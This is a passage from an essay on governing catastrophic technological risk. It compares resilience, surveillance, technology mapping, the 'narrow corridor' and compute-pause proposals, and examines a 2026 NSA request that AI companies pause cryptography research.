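Narayanan and Kapoor favour similar policies for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in few hands, which they call nonproliferation. Nonproliferation policies include licences for building advanced models and bans on releasing models that anyone can download. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and costs keep falling, so they expect nonproliferation to require ever harsher rules. If a dangerous model leaked anyway, a society that had relied on this approach would have few other defences.

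*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that restrictions on AI models can gain a few months at most before freely available models catch up. It proposes using AI to look for security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying people who report them. Free software has for years found flaws far faster than any person can, and the paper argues that defenders gained more from it than attackers because defenders know their own systems better. It would guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker needs these supplies however good the AI's advice is.

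By their own account, organizations change slowly, which is a problem for this plan. An attacker can use new technology right away, while a hospital may take years to replace its old software. They also concede that the US government is bad at work that requires many agencies to cooperate, which tempts presidents to issue restrictions on their own. Even the companies that understand the danger can be slow. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an August letter that called for decisive use of "the defenders' window". The same week, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

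The case for resilience does not depend entirely on AI being a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the comparison with earlier technologies but argues that resilience policies may still be right, because slowing defence is especially dangerous while adversaries speed up their attacks.

### Surveillance that outsiders could check

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic dangers and still leave people at least as free as they are now. He calls such a system "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, based on mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He has not designed one, and he thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept anything like Bostrom's Panopticon.

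He is encouraged by how little earlier designers tried. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, and few have divided the work among groups with different motives. He also notes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi knew about most of the people it watched, yet seems to do far less harm. Courts, competitors and journalists are probably much of the reason, and a government that controlled all of them could do much more harm with the same data.

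Narrow surveillance already exists in a few places. SecureDNA, a free service, checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. Encryption keeps the orders private and hides the list from customers. The service examines purchases, so it cannot record a political meeting as a camera worn around the neck could.

However, the public cannot check that a secret list contains only dangerous sequences, and publishing the list would help attackers. Independent experts could inspect it, but everyone else would have to trust them. A mathematical proof can show that software follows its rules, but it cannot stop a later government from changing them.

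### Looking inside the urn

Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, offers two modest additions to Bostrom's remedies. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects to treating invention as a blind draw from an urn. He wants researchers to map how technologies depend on one another, so that governments can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. The map need not be complete. He compares it to a mechanic's knowledge of a car, which covers the likely causes of failure but not every part.

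Some dangers would be hard to put on a map. For example, Australian researchers accidentally created a much deadlier mousepox virus while trying to make mice infertile. A good map would also help attackers. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of nuclear weapons, once told an interviewer that there was a very simple way to make a crude atomic bomb. Taylor named the main ingredients but refused to explain the method. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design.

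Ćirković also proposes reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the scientist Ye Wenjie invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes many real people in a similar way, so heavy surveillance could create new attackers. A novel is weak evidence for this, and Aum Shinrikyo arose in a democracy. Even if he is right, surveillance that stopped 99% of attackers would have to increase their number a hundredfold for as many to get through as without surveillance.

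### Between a weak state and an overbearing one

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that liberty survives only where the state and society keep each other in check. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply this to advanced AI. A state that is too weak cannot keep order or protect people's rights, and one that is too strong suppresses its citizens. AI could upset the balance in either direction, by helping officials watch everyone or by giving small groups abilities that overwhelm the police. Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, warns that a government can adopt AI too slowly to keep up with criminals, or so fast that it enables surveillance.

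Bullock and his co-authors recommend technology that protects privacy, human oversight of automated decisions and new ways for citizens to take part in government. These measures may not be enough if AI makes ordinary people less necessary. The paper cites research suggesting that factory work helped democracy by making mass protest both more likely and more costly to suppress. If machines did most of the work, a government would have less to fear from a strike.

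MacAskill's goal of viatopia is meant to put society on course for an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be, by combining openness to many moral views with very low existential risk and careful collective decisions. A perfectly safe world in which nobody could question the government would not qualify. The idea is useful for judging safeguards, since it counts against any that later generations could not remove, but it includes no method for lowering the risk.

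### One person with a cheap weapon

These proposals face their hardest test if one person could kill millions with a cheap weapon and a few people would do so regardless of the consequences to themselves. Bostrom guesses that there would be about 8,000 such people, enough to kill everyone if each killed a million others. An open society's prospects would then depend largely on whether anyone could defend against the weapon.

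Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, uses the term "dominant" for a destructive recipe that is extremely difficult to defend against in any circumstances. Bostrom's "easy nukes" would come close. Nielsen thinks that the only protection against some such recipes would be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them. This is how the proposals compare:

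| Proposal | A pathogen that filters and vaccines can stop | A home-made bomb that nothing can stop | What its supporters might concede in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive acceleration | Works if the defences are ready in time | Fails | A deep worldwide cut in AI computing power for one or two years |
| Resilience | Works if the defences are ready in time | Helps survivors but cannot stop repeated attacks | Limits on access to dangerous models while defenders prepare |
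| Provably beneficial surveillance | Could catch attackers who buy special materials | Might work, but would have to watch homes | Limits on some basic science |
| Mapping and deradicalization | Gives some warning and may reduce the number of attackers | Helps only if researchers spot the danger early and keep it secret | A Panopticon, if nothing milder would prevent disaster |
| Narrow corridor | Warns against both too little and too much state power | The corridor may close | Limits on who can use dangerous abilities |
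| Viatopia | Offers no defence of its own | Offers no defence of its own | Locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in |

Once people know how to make the bomb, only surveillance has much chance of stopping even most of the attackers. That surveillance would no longer be narrow, because catching someone assembling a weapon from glass and metal in a kitchen would require watching kitchens. The corridor would then close, since any state strong enough to prevent the attacks would also be strong enough to crush its opponents. Defensive technology helps keep the corridor open, because a society that can stop an epidemic with filters and vaccines needs less policing.

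Buterin has worked out his emergency concession in the most detail, though it deals with AI and would do nothing about a recipe already public. He would first make AI's users, suppliers and developers legally liable for the damage it does, and perhaps also the owners of equipment it hacks. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all signed a permit every week. Each permit would cover every chip, so a government could not easily exempt its own army. Consumer devices would not need permits. Buterin calls this a stopgap because he expects that in five years a laptop will do what takes a supercomputer today.

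Any one of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign the permits, and could keep it stopped indefinitely. To enforce Buterin's time limit, the chips would also need a way to restart after two years unless all three bodies agreed to extend the pause.

### The NSA and the codebreakers

In late 2026 the US government faced a milder version of this problem. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates, and AI was getting better at finding weaknesses in it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two attacks that researchers had found using the company's AI. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in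 use.

The companies handled later discoveries more secretively. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes months of private talks between the government and the AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the government asked the companies to pause this work, and one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal it.

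Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, added that the NSA wanted any further research left to a small team working closely with the agency. On 5 December the two companies responded with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. Two days later, Abdullahi (2026), in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research*, cited a Reuters report that the agency was considering limits on such research.

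Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent several basic tools of modern cryptography, argued for careful disclosure without slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she reasoned that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her argument is strong if replacing vulnerable encryption takes years. If four other groups each have a 10% chance per year of finding the same attack, the chance that at least one finds it is 34% within a year and 88% within five. Research also helps people choose safe replacements. For example, Anthropic's researchers found a weakness in HAWK before any working system depended on it.

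The case for a pause is stronger over a few months. Attacks that haven't been discovered can't be stolen, and the companies could use the time to improve their own security. But the request, as reported, has all three features of what Narayanan and Kapoor call extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, it restricts researchers instead of attackers, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think each of these features calls for stronger justification. In the request's favour, it was not an order, and the companies evidently felt able to respond without announcing a pause.

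Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because it feared that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The NSA is also a poor judge of when to reveal a security flaw, because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. In 2017 hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers in British hospitals.

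### Safeguards and what they cost

Supporters of these proposals favour many of the same safeguards. Buterin would limit his pause to industrial chips and a year or two. Nielsen sees promise in outside oversight and competition. Narayanan and Kapoor, who insist that governments justify any restriction, also want legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. Deudney's mutual restraint and Toner's support for outside audits fit the same pattern. A pause on cryptography research could include all of these safeguards, but each has a possible cost:

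| Safeguard | How it could apply to the pause | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The pause covers only attacks on encryption in wide use | Researchers may find a dangerous attack through work it does not cover |
| Public reasons | The government announces the pause and explains it | Rivals learn that an attack may be possible |
| Expiry date | The pause ends after six months unless Congress renews it | It may end before banks have replaced their encryption |
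| Independent review | Cryptographers from outside the NSA examine the findings | More people are in a position to leak them |
| Right to dissent | Researchers may criticize the pause and report abuses | A critic may give away a useful clue |

Losing secrecy can matter, as Zimmerman's bomb design shows. In the cryptography case, though, the loss was probably small by December, because newspapers had already reported the request and the NSA had publicly urged organizations to upgrade their encryption.

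Deliberation can cause dangerous delays. If infections double every three days, two days of deliberation mean about 60% more cases by the time a government acts. If someone is building a bomb, a two-day delay could lead to the destruction of a city. But officials can sometimes act first and justify themselves afterwards. American law lets the attorney general order emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, then gives the government seven days to apply to a court. Researchers who find a flaw in software often give the manufacturer 90 days to fix it before they publish. Replacing the world's encryption would take far longer, but a longer disclosure deadline would still prevent officials from keeping a weakness secret permanently.

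Secret reviewers can also become too willing to approve what officials want. The court that oversees American intelligence surveillance repeatedly authorized the bulk collection of phone records from 2006 onwards, after hearing only from the government. Snowden's leak allowed opponents to challenge the programme in an ordinary federal court, and in 2015 the judges ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorized it.
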